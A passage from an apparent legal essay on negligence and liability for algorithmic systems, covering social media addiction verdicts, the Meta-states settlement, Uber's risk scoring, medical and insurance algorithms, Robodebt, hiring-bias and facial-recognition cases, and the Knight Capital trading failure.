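The companies' main factual defence was that something else had harmed K.G.M. In 2023 they had compared the plaintiffs to a teenager who attends several high schools and then sues all of them without specifying which one harmed her. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) quotes Meta's statement after the verdict that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". That is probably true, but the jurors did not need to link it to a single app, because in California a harm can have several substantial factors, each of which need only have contributed in more than a remote or trivial way.

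Jurors reached their verdict on 25 March 2026, after more than 40 hours of deliberation over nine days, according to Fortune (2026). The Daily Journal reports that they split 10 to 2 on the negligence questions. That margin is enough in a California civil case. They awarded $3 million in compensation and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to Google. They also found malice and added $3 million in punitive damages, divided in the same proportions.

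| | Compensation | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $2.1 million | $2.1 million | $4.2 million |
| Google | $0.9 million | $0.9 million | $1.8 million |
| Both | $3 million | $3 million | $6 million |

The 70/30 split in K.G.M.'s case is not comparable with the 67/33 split in *Benavides* because the *Verdict Form* on damages listed only Meta and YouTube, whose percentages had to add up to 100. Jurors could not assign a share to K.G.M., her family or another app. In *Benavides*, the Miami case, the form included McGee, so jurors could assign him two thirds of the fault. In a chatbot case, a developer would benefit greatly if the form included the user.

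Jurors needed clear and convincing evidence to find malice, as the Miami jurors did to award punitive damages. LexBlog reports that K.G.M.'s lawyers used company documents and witnesses to show that Meta and YouTube knew of the danger, and it infers from the punitive award that jurors found the conduct knowing and deliberate. One juror, who gave her name as Victoria, said, "We wanted them to feel it." Companies of this size probably would not feel $3 million, but both sides can also use a test case to estimate what similar claims may be worth.

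On 9 June Kuhl denied the companies' motions for a new trial and again rejected their Section 230 defence, according to Insurance Journal (2026). ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that both companies had appealed by mid-July. Their best argument may be that the effect of an endless feed's design cannot be separated from the posts in it, which a higher court could accept.

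The R Street Institute's *What K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms Means for Liability and Free Speech* warns that if the word "design" is enough to avoid speech protections, AI developers may make their models refuse lawful requests, because almost everything a model does reflects some design decision. The institute wants courts to separate claims about a mechanism that creates a risk by itself from claims that really object to generated words. Kuhl's approach already comes close to this. It would cover a companion app that messages a lonely user at night to bring him back, whatever the message contains, but would not easily cover a model's habit of agreeing with delusions. However, the instruction about third-party content may not apply to a chatbot, since the words are its own. A plaintiff could then ask jurors to consider the replies as well as the features around them.

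### The settlement with the states

Meta still faced a much larger case, brought in 2023 by a group of states that accused it of misleading the public about the risks of its platforms and collecting data on children under 13. Meta denied the allegations. The federal trial began on 18 August 2026, and the two sides announced a settlement eight days later, subject to the judge's approval, according to the California Attorney General. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that the main agreement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories and is worth up to $17.1 billion, while Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion. Under the main agreement, Meta will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and another $5 billion if other major social media companies adopt the same safety changes (MLex, 2026).

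The settlement is more informative about precautions than about negligence. It does not establish that Meta was negligent, and the states had sued under consumer-protection and privacy laws. GBH (2026) reports that users aged 13 to 18 will have a daily limit of 120 minutes across Instagram and Facebook, no access between midnight and 6 a.m. and no notifications between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m. Meta must also check ages more rigorously. WNYC's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* reports that the company must hire an independent auditor who has broad access to information and may talk to the attorneys general.

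The complaint in Kuhl's cases listed 22 safer designs, including age verification, parental controls, limits on session length and blocks at certain times of day. Meta has now agreed to versions of these four, which makes it hard to argue that they are infeasible. Courts generally do not let plaintiffs use a defendant's later improvements as proof of its earlier negligence, but this rule does not normally cover improvements by a competitor. A plaintiff suing TikTok or YouTube could therefore cite Meta's changes.

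In *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026), Meta calls the measures a "new industry standard" and urges TikTok and YouTube to adopt them, because teenagers whom one app restricts "simply move to another". This is a reasonable point under Hand's formula. If a time limit on Instagram mostly sends teenagers to TikTok, Meta loses users and the limit prevents less harm than it appears to. The agreement addresses this by tightening as rivals join, so that the default two-hour limit would become one hour, but a judge presiding over one company's trial cannot do the same.

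### What Uber knew about a ride

The Uber trials were about an algorithm that matches drivers with passengers. Thousands of passengers have sued Uber over assaults by drivers. In 2025 a San Francisco jury heard the first of more than 500 suits in California's state courts, brought by a woman the court called Jessica C. over an assault in 2016. She recovered nothing because, according to one of her lawyers, cited in Claims Journal's *Uber Found Not Liable in First US Trial Over Driver Sexual Assault* (2025), jurors found that Uber's safety measures were negligent but that the negligence was not a substantial factor in her harm.

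The risk score became important in the next trial, which concerned an Uber driver's assault of 19-year-old Jaylynn Dean in Arizona on 15 November 2023. Auto Connected Car News' *Federal Jury Finds Uber Liable For Sexual Assault In Bellwether Litigation Verdict* (2026) reports that internal documents in evidence described Safety Risk Assessed Dispatch (S-RAD), an algorithm that assesses risk when Uber assigns a driver. S-RAD had scored Dean's trip 0.81 out of 1, indicating elevated risk, and Uber sent the driver without warning her, according to JURIST's *Uber ordered to pay $8.5 million in bellwether sexual assault case*.

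In February 2026 the federal jury in Phoenix nevertheless rejected claims that Uber had been negligent and that its app was defective. It awarded no punitive damages, although Dean had asked for more than $120 million, Courthouse News reports. Uber still had to pay $8.5 million because jurors found that the driver was its apparent agent. Under this doctrine, a company is liable for a person's wrongdoing if it led the victim to reasonably believe that the person was acting on its behalf. Uber treats its drivers as independent contractors, but its advertising invites people to "ride with Uber". A juror quoted in Best Law Firms' *Uber's Fight Over Sexual Assault Claims* thought it was easy for Dean to believe that the driver was an employee.

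| Trial | Was the company negligent? | Did its negligence cause the harm? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jessica C. (state court, 2025) | Yes | No | Uber not liable |
| Dean (federal court, February 2026) | No | Not applicable | $8.5 million, because the driver was an apparent agent |
| K.G.M. (state court, March 2026) | Yes, Meta and YouTube | Yes | $6 million |

Uber said the verdict affirmed that it had acted responsibly, and that it would appeal. These positions are consistent because apparent agency does not depend on how careful the company was. Even a perfect risk model would have helped Uber on that claim only if it had prevented the assault. Bloomberg Government's *Uber Unfazed by Sexual Assault Trial Verdicts* (2026) reports a third verdict by late April. Verus' *Updates From the Consolidated MDL* (2026) quotes a comment that one later award was "a tiny fraction of previous demands"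 and lists two more federal trials for September.

### Failing to predict a harm, and predicting it without acting

The Phoenix jury rejected negligence despite the score of 0.81. The jurors gave no reasons, but there is a respectable argument for their answer. A score of 0.81 need not mean an 81% chance of assault. Suppose one ride in 5 million ends in a serious assault, and the riskiest 1% of rides account for 30% of those assaults. A model that identified those rides would be useful, because they are 30 times as dangerous as the average ride. But only about one in 167,000 of them would end in a serious assault. If Uber refused them all, many people would have to find another way home, often late at night, which has its own dangers.

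The argument does not excuse doing nothing. If an assault does $8.5 million of harm, the figure that the jury put on Dean's injuries, the expected loss on each flagged ride is

$8,500,000 ÷ 167,000 ≈ $51

A precaution that prevented one in ten of these assaults would be worth up to about $5 per flagged ride. A message to the passenger, a different driver or an automatic recording might well cost less, although passengers may soon stop reading a message that thousands of them receive needlessly. On these invented figures, Dean's case would depend on whether any of those measures works.

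If a company never predicted the harm, the plaintiff would have to prove that a careful company would have looked for the danger and found it, as the patient must in the triage example. If the company did predict the harm, its own records establish most of this, and the plaintiff has to show that the prediction was reliable enough to justify a workable response. Dean's lawyers had the company's prediction as evidence but still lost the negligence claim.

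K.G.M.'s lawyers did better with less specific evidence. They had no score for K.G.M. on a particular night, only evidence of what the companies knew about young users in general. But the alleged danger came from the companies' own features, which they could change for every minor at once, whereas Uber was trying to anticipate a crime by someone else. The 23 lockouts in *Benavides* also had an advantage over S-RAD's score because they recorded what McGee had already done, so jurors did not have to trust a forecast. Of the allegations against OpenAI, those over Tumbler Ridge differ most from Dean's case because the alleged warning came from trained staff, not from a score.

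If a high score were enough to prove negligence, companies would have a reason not to calculate scores. The Phoenix verdict gives them little reason to stop, at least on the negligence claim. On the Los Angeles verdict form, jurors had to decide what Meta knew or reasonably should have known, so a company that could easily have measured a serious danger but chose not to may be no better off than one that measured it and did nothing.

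## What must an organisation do before it lets an algorithm decide about people?

Jurors in the Uber and social media trials could decide whether a company had been careless, but people whom an algorithm refuses a job, a benefit or a nursing home stay often cannot get a jury to decide that. Their loss is usually financial, and negligence law mostly does not compensate for purely financial loss. The decision-maker may also be a state agency immune from ordinary tort claims, or a federal statute may displace the state law that a negligence claim relies on. Their lawyers have therefore sued under contracts, constitutions, discrimination statutes and the duties of public bodies, which require different kinds of care. Medicine stays closest to ordinary negligence because a wrong decision can physically injure the patient.

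### Doctors who follow or override software

When a doctor consults software, courts apply the professional standard and ask what a competent specialist would have done with the same patient and the same output. A doctor can be careless in either following the software or overriding it. Suppose a hospital's software flags 100 patients a month for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and ten of them have it. A doctor who dismisses every alert unread will be right about 90 patients but will still have treated the other ten carelessly. A doctor who examines a flagged patient, finds another explanation for the fever and records it has probably met the standard, even if the patient turns out to have sepsis.

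Few judges have had to apply this reasoning. In *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, Mello and Guha (2024) reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries from AI or other software, some of them outside medicine. The medical cases involved software that manages care or resources, software that physicians consult when they make decisions, and software inside devices such as infusion pumps. Their journal article, *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2024), describes the signals from this case law as "somewhat faint". The count probably understates how often patients have strong claims, because suits that settle early usually leave no opinion to study. Much of the case law also concerns conventional software, which judges have not distinguished from AI.

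The clearest example of a doctor following bad advice is *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* (2023). Physicians accepted the output of a heart-screening program that classified a young adult with a family history of congenital heart defects as "normal", and the patient died weeks later. The court let the claim against the physicians go to trial on the allegation that they should have questioned the result or reached the correct one themselves. It dismissed the negligence claim against the developer because the developer was not a "healthcare provider" under state law and because the licence, according to HLC's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*, left the clinic with final responsibility for interpreting scans.

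That result is defensible, since the physicians knew the patient and the developer did not. But the patient never agreed to the licence, and physicians may grow complacent about a program that saves them time, as the plaintiffs in *Benavides* said drivers did with Autopilot. Other courts have let negligence claims against medical software developers proceed, so a developer's risk of liability depends heavily on the state and the contract.

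Patients do better against a developer when they can say what was wrong with the software. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, the court allowed a claim that a confusing interface had led physicians to believe they had scheduled care when they had not. Plaintiffs who show only that a device's software failed often lose. Mark Walters likewise lost to OpenAI when he could not name a precaution it had missed. Federal law blocks state injury claims altogether for certain medical devices that the Food and Drug Administration has reviewed.

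A hospital that deploys an algorithm has its own duties. In *Ambrose v. St. Joseph's Hospital of Atlanta*, the plaintiffs alleged that the hospital had failed to update the software on a surgical microscope. They could sue for ordinary negligence instead of malpractice because the software performed administrative functions. A court might reason the same way about the hospital in the triage example.

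Mello and Guha advise hospitals to decide how closely to test and monitor a tool by estimating how often it errs, how likely staff are to catch an error in time, how much harm an uncaught error would do, and how likely an injured patient is to win compensation. The first three are close to the probability (P) and size (L) of the loss in Hand's formula. A nurse at a crowded emergency desk has seconds to notice a wrong ranking, so a triage model needs more testing than a tool whose output a specialist has time to review. Mello and Guha also think hospitals have the bargaining power to make developers disclose how they validated a model and what data it expects, and to make them pay for errors in its output.

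### An insurer's promise that physicians decide

In a suit against UnitedHealth, patients who needed care after a serious illness or injury allege that the company used a program called nH Predict in place of physicians' judgment. The program estimates how much care a patient needs by comparison with similar patients, and employees allegedly had to follow it or risk dismissal. The patients had bought Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers sell as an alternative to the federal Medicare programme. Some paid for their own care, and others went without and allegedly grew sicker or died. UnitedHealth denies that it uses nH Predict to decide coverage.

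In *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* (2025), Judge John Tunheim of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota granted a motion to dismiss for five of seven claims, including negligence per se and insurance bad faith. He dismissed them because a court would have had to judge whether the denials, or the use of the nH Predict algorithm, were reasonable. Federal Medicare standards already govern how Medicare Advantage plans make coverage decisions, and Congress barred states from regulating the same subject.

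The claims for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith survived because they required no such judgment. UnitedHealth told customers in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians made the decisions. A court can use ordinary contract principles to compare that statement with what the company did. Tunheim also excused the plaintiffs from completing Medicare's four-level appeals process. They alleged that UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever a patient won an appeal and paid the few claims that got near the end, so that no case ever became ready for a judge.

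The surviving test does not depend on accuracy. UnitedHealth would have broken its promise if nH Predict had replaced the physicians, even if its predictions were always right, and these claims would probably fail if physicians had really made each decision, even if the predictions were badly wrong. The hard question at trial would be how much a physician must do for a decision to count as the physician's own. Signing a prediction that nobody questioned seems unlikely to be enough. An insurer could avoid this particular claim by telling customers that software helps to decide, but it would still have to follow the federal rules, which require attention to the patient's medical history, the treating physician's recommendations and the clinical notes.

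The plaintiffs allege that more than 90% of the denials patients appealed were reversed. If an insurer denies 1,000 claims and nine of the ten patients who appeal win, the insurer has made at least nine mistakes, but nobody has examined the other 990 denials. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the overall error rate could be far lower than 90%. The reversals are still a reason for an insurer to audit a sample of the denials that nobody appealed, and doing so would give it a much better answer to the allegation.

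The tool's history remained open to discovery after the negligence claims were dismissed. In a discovery order of March 2026, also titled *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* (2026), the court required UnitedHealth to produce records of nH Predict's design goals, its expected benefits and whether the company had built it to replace physicians. UnitedHealth must also produce its internal AI Review Board's records on the program and documents on how it evaluated and disciplined the staff who made recommendations. It may withhold the source code and the underlying data. The order cites a Senate investigation which found that the company's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using nH Predict. On 1 September 2026 the US District Court for the District of Minnesota let UnitedHealth amend its answer and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their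 experts. The case remains a proposed class action, and the court has made no findings of fact.

### Accusations of fraud and debt without a human check

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using a program called MiDAS to detect fraud. When the program flagged a claimant, it sent a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person no longer checked. If the claimant didn't reply within ten days, the program could record a finding of fraud with no employee involved. The state then demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of up to four times their amount, and could take the money from wages and tax refunds. When the agency later reviewed about 22,000 of the fully automated findings, it found no fraud in 93% of them.

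The claimants could not easily sue the state for negligence, because Michigan law gives its agencies broad immunity from tort claims. They relied instead on due process, the constitutional rule that the government must give people notice and a chance to be heard before it takes their property. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), a divided Michigan Supreme Court held that people could sue the state for damages if it violated their right to due process under the state constitution. Later that year, Michigan agreed to settle the case for $20 million.

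The federal suit, *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, targeted agency officials and the contractors behind the system. In 2019 the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Michigan, refused the officials immunity at the pleading stage and let the due process claim against them continue. The officials later won on summary judgment. The state itself was a better defendant because it is hard to prove that one employee caused a failure that many people built into a system.

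How much process a government owes depends on a balance that the US Supreme Court set out in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Judges weigh the person's interest, the risk of a wrong decision and the probable value of an extra safeguard against the burden on the government. This is close to Hand's formula. Suppose an employee's review costs $100 and a wrongful finding of fraud costs a claimant $5,000. At a 93% error rate, a review that caught only half of the errors would save

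0.93 × 0.5 × $5,000 = $2,325

per case. Michigan would have struggled to call that too expensive, although it did not know the error rate when it switched the system on. It could have learned it by having staff check the first few hundred findings before sending any demands.

Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated debts by a method that more computing could not fix. From 2015 the government spread welfare recipients' annual income from tax records evenly across the year and compared it with the earnings they had reported. But entitlement depended on what a person had actually earned in each fortnight. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, lost the job, and correctly claimed benefits for the second half would have an annual income of A$26,000, or an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The calculation would therefore show A$1,000 of apparently undeclared income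 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, and produce a debt. The government told people to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

In November 2019, in *Amato v Commonwealth*, the government conceded in the Federal Court that it had no lawful basis for such a debt. In a class action, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth*, claimants then sought the money back as unjust enrichment, which requires no proof of carelessness, and added a claim in negligence. The government settled in November 2020, just before the trial. It agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation, or roughly A$280 each for some 400,000 people before legal costs, in addition to refunds and cancelled debts worth about A$1.7 billion.

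No judge decided whether the government had been negligent. Justice Bernard Murphy, who approved the settlement in 2021, saw real difficulties in the negligence claim because it was uncertain whether the government owed welfare recipients a duty of care when it carried out its statutory functions. The unlawful averaging would have been strong evidence of breach, but the claim would still have failed without a duty.

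The claim grew stronger in 2023, when a royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel witnesses, reported on the legal warnings officials had received. The class then reopened the case and alleged misfeasance in public office, a tort that requires an official to have knowingly or recklessly exceeded their powers. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to the Federal Court's approval. This is more than four times the earlier compensation, although neither settlement decided fault.

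### Hiring software and unequal results

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through the hiring platform that Workday supplies to employers. He says he was qualified for the jobs and that every application was rejected, one at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he sent it. He sued Workday, not the employers, under federal laws against discrimination by race, age and disability.

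In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), Workday argued that these laws cover employers but not their software suppliers. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this argument on a motion to dismiss. The statutes define an employer to include its "agent", and employers had allegedly delegated to Workday the job of rejecting applicants. She contrasted this with an employer using a spreadsheet to filter people by birthdate, where the spreadsheet takes no part in the decision. At the hearing, she had asked Workday about a supplier that secretly builds a tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers would lack the intent needed for a claim of deliberate discrimination, so nobody would be liable unless the supplier was liable as their agent.

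Lin dismissed Mobley's claim that Workday had discriminated intentionally, because being aware of unequal results is not the same as intending them. Mobley's main theory is disparate impact, under which a neutral practice can be unlawful because of its effects. A plaintiff must identify the practice and show that it caused a significant disadvantage for a protected group. Under the federal law on race and sex, the employer must then prove that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. Even if it does, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refused a less discriminatory alternative. The rule on age is easier for employers, who need only a reasonable explanation other than age.

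An employer or supplier can check a screening tool for disparities by comparing pass rates between groups. Suppose the tool passes 200 of 1,000 white applicants and 120 of 1,000 Black applicants. The pass rates are 20% and 12%, so the second is 60% of the first, and US agencies have traditionally treated anything under 80% as a warning sign. The organisation would then have to check whether the scores predict job performance. If they do, the tool can still be lawful despite the disparity.

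Mobley did not have such figures when he sued. Lin accepted his rejections as a substitute, comparing them to one employer rejecting more than a hundred similar applicants. The comparison is generous because those applicants would have different CVs, while Mobley presumably sent much the same one each time. Something in it unrelated to race, age or disability could have led the software to reject him every time. His allegations may be enough to justify asking Workday for its data, but he will need that data to win.

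Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* describes a 2025 ruling that let Mobley notify other applicants who might join the age claim. HR Dive reports that Workday argued in January 2026 that the federal age law gives job applicants no disparate-impact claim. Two appeals courts elsewhere in the country have held the same, but Judge Lin had concluded otherwise in 2024. On 22 June 2026 she refused to dismiss most of the plaintiffs' new claims, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). One of these claims alleges that the software treats gaps in work history as a sign of illness or disability. Workday replied that the claims are false and that its tools do not make hiring decisions. It also said that it tests the tools rigorously for harm to protected groups, but no court has yet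 examined those tests.

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement. The order did not repeal the statutes, so private plaintiffs like Mobley can still rely on them but must pay for the statistical work themselves.

### Police who had not checked for bias

South Wales Police began a trial in 2017 of cameras that used NEC's NeoFace Watch software to compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. Edward Bridges challenged the trial, partly under the public sector equality duty. That duty, in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, requires British public authorities to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination when they make decisions. A lower court rejected his claim because nobody had shown any reason to think the software was biased.

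On 11 August 2020, in *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales*, the Court of Appeal held that this reasoning "put the cart before the horse". The duty exists so that an authority does not overlook a problem it has not yet noticed. It requires the authority to take reasonable steps to find out what it does not know, before the decision and for as long as the policy continues. The police had never satisfied themselves, directly or through an independent check, that the software was free of unacceptable racial or sex bias. They therefore broke the law, although the court noted in its press summary that there was no clear evidence of bias.

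The judges rejected all three of the police's answers. One was that an officer reviewed every match before anyone approached a member of the public. The judges replied that people also make mistakes recognising faces, and that checking each match did not show the force whether the software was biased.

Another was an officer's analysis of 290 alerts, of which 82 were correct and 208 were false. About 98% of the people in each group were white, and the officer saw no bias. The judges pointed out that he did not know how many people of each race or sex had walked past the cameras, because the system deleted their data almost immediately. Without those numbers, the figures prove little. Suppose the cameras scanned 100,000 people and wrongly flagged 205 white people and three others. If 2,000 of the passers-by were not white, the false alert rate was about 0.2% for white people and 0.15% for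 everyone else. If only 500 were not white, their rate was 0.6%, three times the rate for white people. The analysis also found that 82% of the alerts for women were false, against 66% for men. Two women with unusually generic faces accounted for many of the women's false alerts, but the gap was a reason to investigate.

The remaining answer came from a witness in NEC's group, who said the training data was balanced between men and women and ethnically varied but would not release its details because they were commercially sensitive. The judges accepted that a company might have good reason for secrecy, but an authority cannot delegate its duty to a supplier. An authority that cannot get the details could presumably test the software on a set of faces whose race and sex it knows, or buy from a supplier that discloses more.

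Bridges also won on two other grounds, one of them that officers had too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras. The Court of Appeal dismissed his remaining two grounds. He received a declaration that the police had acted unlawfully, but no damages. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, a British government advisory body, expected the ruling to affect public authorities' use of algorithms generally (*Public sector equality duty and bias in algorithms*, 2020).

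### Who must prove what

| Case | Rule | What the claimant must show | Check allegedly or actually missing | Outcome and stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sampson* | Professional negligence | A competent doctor would have questioned the result, and the patient would have been spared | The physicians' own review | Claim against physicians sent to trial; developer dismissed |
| UnitedHealth | Contract and good faith | The company broke its promise about who decides | A physician's decision | Survived a motion to dismiss; parties gathering evidence |
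| *Bauserman* | Due process | The state took property without proper notice and a hearing | Human review and effective notice | $20 million settlement after a ruling that damages were available |
| Robodebt | Unjust enrichment, negligence, later misfeasance | For unjust enrichment, no lawful basis for the debt | Proof of fortnightly income | Settled twice; no ruling on negligence |
| *Mobley* | Disparate impact | A significant difference between groups, caused by the tool | Comparing pass rates and validating scores | Survived motions to dismiss; no finding of discrimination |
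| *Bridges* | Public sector equality duty | The force did not make reasonable enquiries | Testing for bias | Final judgment for Bridges on appeal |

Using an untested system is a wrong in itself only under the last of these rules. In negligence, it is at most a breach, and the injured person must still prove causation. Disparate impact law does not require testing. An employer can be liable for unequal results it cannot justify even if it checked its software carefully, and if the results are equal, it has broken no rule by failing to check. Due process falls between these approaches. A state wrongs someone by denying a hearing even if the hearing would have confirmed the fraud, but the person may recover only a nominal sum without proof of a real loss.

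The difference matters most when someone else holds the evidence. Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020), in *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, ask how to divide the burden of testing an algorithm between the government and the person it affects. Bridges would have lost a disparate-impact case, because the police had deleted the data he needed and NEC would not release the rest. The equality duty put the burden on the police, who were able to do the work. American law has no general equivalent for private companies, although the Federal Trade Commission reached a similar result in its action against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over facial recognition.

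One weakness of a duty to enquire is that an authority, once it has rigorously considered its test results, can decide how much weight to give them. A police force that found a modest bias might therefore lawfully keep using the software. Anyone the software then misidentified would need to rely on another law to recover compensation, but could use the force's test results as evidence.

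## What do regulators treat as reasonable care?

South Wales Police lost in court because they had not checked their cameras for bias, although nobody had proved that the cameras were biased. Some American regulators can act on a similar basis. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection agency, sued the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for using facial recognition without reasonable precautions, and filed a proposed settlement at the same time. Cases like this are more informative about reasonable care than most verdicts, because an agency, unlike a jury, has to write down which precautions it thinks a company missed.

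### Acting before anyone proves an injury

Unlike the patient in the triage case, a regulator can usually act without proving an injury. It only has to show that a practice is likely to hurt people, or that a company has broken a rule or a condition of its permit. No victim has to come forward or pay a lawyer. But victims often receive nothing, and private parties cannot sue under the statute the FTC enforces.

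Most of these cases end in a consent order, in which the company agrees to take certain steps and the agency drops its claims. The order usually comes with a complaint or a set of findings. The complaint describes conduct the agency considers unlawful, while the order sets out what the company must do from then on, which may be more than the law requires of anyone else. Rite Aid had already signed such an order in 2010, over data security, and the FTC (2023) attached it to the new complaint. Under that order's standard wording, Rite Aid signed only to settle the matter and admitted no violation.

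Judges have been cautious about treating FTC settlements as statements of law. *FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide* (2015) concerned a hotel chain whose computer systems hackers had broken into three times. The federal appeals court in Philadelphia thought earlier consent orders were little help in working out what the law required, because they contained no admission of liability and dealt with future conduct. It found earlier complaints more helpful, because a company could compare its own practices with those the FTC had objected to. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), another appeals court threw out an order that told a medical laboratory to make its data security reasonable without prohibiting any specific practice. The court reviewed those terms only because LabMD had refused to settle.

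In a negligence case, a consent order against one company is weak evidence of what another company had to do, but the complaint behind it is better evidence of what the other company should have foreseen. For example, a retailer that installs facial recognition in 2026 can't easily argue that it didn't know the system might misidentify people.

### The FTC's unfairness test

The FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive" practices. A deceptive practice misleads consumers. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. The FTC cited this test in its case against Rite Aid.

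The *Wyndham* judges described this as a cost-benefit analysis that weighs the probability and size of the harm against what stronger precautions would cost consumers. That is close to Hand's formula, but the FTC can add up losses that nobody would sue over. Imagine that a retailer's cameras lead staff to accuse 10,000 innocent customers a year, and that each accusation does $200 of harm. Measuring false alerts and deleting the worst photographs would cost $300,000 and prevent half of the accusations, which would save

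0.5 × 10,000 × $200 = $1,000,000

The retailer should do it under either test. But no customer will hire a lawyer over $200.

The tests also treat the victim's own conduct differently. Comparative fault usually only reduces a plaintiff's award, but under the unfairness test an injury that consumers could reasonably have avoided does not count at all. A chatbot company might therefore point to its warnings in its defense against the FTC, much as OpenAI did against Mark Walters. Rite Aid would have struggled to make that argument because it had allegedly told customers nothing about the cameras and instructed employees not to reveal them.

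### Rite Aid's cameras

According to the FTC's complaint, Rite Aid used facial recognition from 2012 to 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting and other misconduct. Employees uploaded photographs to a watchlist of tens of thousands of people, and the company trained them to "push for as many enrollments as possible". The software compared the face of everyone who entered a store with the watchlist photographs and gave each possible match a confidence score. If the score passed a threshold, staff received a phone alert, which generally omitted the score. Most watchlist entries included an instruction to approach the person, ask them to leave and call the police if they refused.

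Rite Aid's alleged carelessness began before the launch. The company did not ask its first supplier whether anyone had tested the software, although the contract disclaimed all responsibility for misidentification. It ran a pilot in a few stores but did not measure false alerts. An internal presentation in favour of expansion listed only one risk, "[m]edia attention and customer acceptance". The company then wrote standards for the lighting and angle of watchlist photographs but regularly ignored them. Its policy gave store staff an hour or two of training, mostly on how to use the software, and the company rarely checked that they had received it.

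Rite Aid's monitoring failures are the hardest to defend. The company required employees to record the outcome of every alert, but between December 2019 and July 2020 they skipped about two thirds of them. In May 2020, employees in the Bronx uploaded a photograph that produced more than 1,000 alerts by July, nearly 5% of all alerts in that period. Over 99% of the photograph's alerts came from stores in or near Los Angeles. Staff recorded an outcome for fewer than 3% of them, always "Bad Match". A rule that suspended a photograph after five bad matches would have caught this at almost no cost and without any machine learning expertise.

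Rite Aid never checked whether errors varied by race or sex, so the FTC had to look for indirect evidence. Low-confidence alerts, which were more likely to be wrong, were significantly more common in stores in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group than in stores in mostly white areas. They were also significantly more common for watchlist entries with typically female names. These are rough proxies, but Edward Bridges had no comparable evidence when he challenged the police in Wales. The FTC also described individual errors. Staff stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match, and they called the police on a Black woman whom the software had matched to a photograph of someone employees described as "a white lady with blonde hair".

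Because the case settled, no court decided whether these allegations were true. The settlement banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. According to the FTC's announcement, the company also had to delete the photographs and any algorithms it had developed from them, tell people when it added them to such a system or acted against them because of it, and send the FTC an annual certificate from its chief executive. Before it deploys any other automated biometric security system, it needs proof that the system is accurate. According to the FTC's guidance for businesses, it must shut the system down if it later has reason to believe that inaccuracies are contributing to a risk of harm. A court might reach the same result in a negligence case after an injury, but companies seldom get such clear instructions from negligence law in advance.

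Mayer Brown's *More Than a Ban on Facial Recognition Use* (2023) connects the Rite Aid case to a policy statement on biometric technology that the FTC had issued earlier that year. Rite Aid had stopped using its facial recognition cameras in 2020, so the FTC applied the general unfairness test to conduct that predated the guidance. Bloomberg Law's *FTC’s Rite Aid Action Puts AI Facial Recognition Users on Notice* (2023) quotes a statement by Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya, who wanted other companies to read the order as "a baseline" for algorithmic fairness programmes. After *Wyndham*, a court would probably give the complaint more weight than the order.

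### How Knight Capital lost $460 million in 45 minutes

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has published an unusually exact account of a bad software release at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. SMARS, the program that sent Knight's orders to the exchanges, was conventional software, not AI. Since 2011, a federal rule had required brokers with direct access to the exchanges to have controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risks, so the SEC had to judge whether Knight's precautions were reasonable.

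In the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), the failure unfolds like this:

1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a trading function, Power Peg, but left its code on the servers.
2. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that told Power Peg to stop once it had completed a customer's order. Nobody retested Power Peg afterwards.
3. In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would start on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on.
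4. From 27 July, Knight installed the new code in stages. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and Knight had no procedure for a second person to check.
5. From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Staff did not normally review such messages, and nobody acted on them.
6. When customers' orders with the reused flag reached the eighth server, it started Power Peg. With no working counter, it kept buying and selling long after it had filled the orders.
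7. While trying to fix the problem, engineers removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then began to run Power Peg too.

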